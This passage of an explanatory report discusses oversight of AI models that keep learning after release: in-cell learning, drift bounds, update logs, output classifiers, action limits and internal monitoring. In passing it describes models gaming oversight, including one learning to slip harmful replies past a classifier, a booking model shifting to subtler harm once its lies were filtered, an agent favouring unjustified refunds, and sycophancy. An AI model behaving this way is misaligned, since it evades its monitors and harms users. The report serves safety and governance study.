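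### Learning without changing the released file

*In-Cell Learning* uses a different boundary, based on how developers compress models. A compressed model may store each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. If three neighbouring codes stand for 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, every number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. Training can therefore move a weight from its released value of 0.20 to 0.24, and rounding will recover the released value exactly.

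The method keeps each weight it trains within that weight's rounding interval, or cell. It stores the changes in a separate file, so the operator can undo them by subtraction. In tests on compressed Qwen3 and Gemma models, it stored 83–99% of a collection of facts this way. In two runs with an 8-billion-weight model, all 6.9 billion constrained weights were still within their cells after training on six successive tasks. The model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task, helped by repeated training on old material.

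The room inside the cells runs out as the model learns more tasks. In runs with a smaller model, each task left 78–85% of the room available before it. If each task left 80%, about 4% would remain after 14 tasks. The operator can make more room by rounding the updated weights to new codes, but this creates a new released file. In the 8-billion-weight runs, the researchers did this after every second task. New tasks still became harder to learn, and the score for a newly learned task fell by about half over the sequence.

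This method makes rollback exact, which is useful when many devices depend on the same file. But an operator can also keep the original file by storing a copy or by putting all new learning in separate, added weights. It is harder to establish whether the updated model is still safe, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the original tests apply to it.

The paper's own results show that a model can get much worse even when every weight is within its permitted range. In one sequence of tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by 8.2 percentage points after the first task, although the released file could still be recovered exactly. In a more extreme case, training had gone badly wrong, and the researchers moved every weight back into its permitted range. The model was still useless, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of about 2 million,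 compared with 11 to 29 for the released model, depending on the text.

A tiny change to each of several billion weights can have a large combined effect. The cells limit how far each weight can move, but those limits come from how the file is stored, not from measurements of the model's behaviour. The certified region in *Provably Safe Model Updates* bases its limits on the model's behaviour, but only for networks small enough to analyse.

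### Drift bounds, logs and separate components

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed broader rules for systems that keep learning. It acknowledges that none of them is fully developed.

**Drift bounds.** A rule that requires a new evaluation after a set amount of drift needs a way to measure drift. The distance between the old and new weights could overstate or understate the change in behavior. Networks with different weights can give identical answers, and the failed in-cell model stopped working even though its weights stayed close to the original's. A better measure is the share of answers that change on a fixed set of requests, with separate results for dangerous topics.

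A drift bound also limits how fast a model can learn, because testing takes time. Suppose a full evaluation takes a week, and testers start on the latest version as soon as they finish the previous one. Just before each evaluation ends, the deployed model has had two weeks of updates since the last version with a complete result. If no more than 2% of its answers may differ from that version's, a model that updates every five hours can change only about 0.03% of its answers per update. It could learn faster only with a shorter evaluation or a looser bound.

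**Update logs.** For each version of a model that learns from live use, operators would record the training data, the reward formula, the test results, and the prompts and tools in use at the time. This log can shorten the search for the cause of a harmful update, though it can't prevent one. The stored data would also let operators retrain an old checkpoint without the harmful examples. But the log would contain users' conversations, so operators would have to decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

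The Oxford proposal would divide a system into stable parts that preserve safe behaviour and plastic parts that learn. Current models have no such division. Freezing some layers doesn't create one, because further training can change later layers so that a warning signal the frozen layers still produce no longer affects the output.

An operator can more easily put the stable part outside the model, for example by using a frozen classifier to check each reply. But a model rewarded for getting replies past the classifier may learn to phrase harmful ones differently. The booking model similarly switched to a subtler harm when a second model filtered out its lies.

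Limiting what the model can do is more reliable than checking what it writes. *RADE* gives the example of a support assistant that can draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. With this limit, the service agent that learned to favour unjustified refunds could have recommended them but not issued them, provided the check did not learn from the same customer ratings.

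*RADE* also argues that a system should store different kinds of learned information in different places. A user's preferences can go into memory, and a supplier's current return policy can go into a document that the system looks up. An operator can correct either within minutes without retraining the model. The weights then need fewer updates, which leaves more time to test each one, though the memory and documents still need to be checked.

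The Oxford researchers also suggest monitoring the model's internal workings, though they say the necessary tools don't yet exist. If they could identify the 50 internal features that produce refusals, for example, software could check those features after every update. This might reveal damage before the model's replies changed. The models in the November 2026 fine-tuning study still recognised harmful requests after their refusals had weakened, so a monitor would also have to check whether recognising harm still led to a refusal.

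Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model while it was in use instead of approving it once. They would face the same detection delays as the operator unless they had more data or better tests. Their main advantage would be independence. When a change raises engagement but reduces safety, as happened with Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, a regulator has less reason than the operator to delay acting.

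### Faults that a freeze preserves

An update freeze is the strictest limit on change, but it keeps every fault the tested version already had. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o likewise restored a version that was already sycophantic. The certified method doesn't fix existing faults either. If the starting model doesn't meet the requirement, no safe region exists around it, and engineers have to repair the model first.

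A model can also get worse after testing even if its weights are frozen. A diagnostic device may make more mistakes after a hospital buys a new scanner or begins treating different patients. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture such a gradual decline, because the decline itself isn't a reportable event. If accuracy fell by half a percentage point a month, a device that started at 92% would be down to 86% after a year.

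Limits on updates can also delay repairs. If an operator allows one update a week and requires each to run for another week under observation, like the soak periods Anthropic adopted, a repair could take two weeks to reach everyone. The operator could exempt urgent repairs, but these can make a fault worse. Knight Capital's losses grew after its engineers removed the new code to try to fix the fault. A safer exemption would let staff switch off the affected feature or restore a version they had recently tested with the current prompts and tools, but still require newly trained repairs to pass the usual tests.
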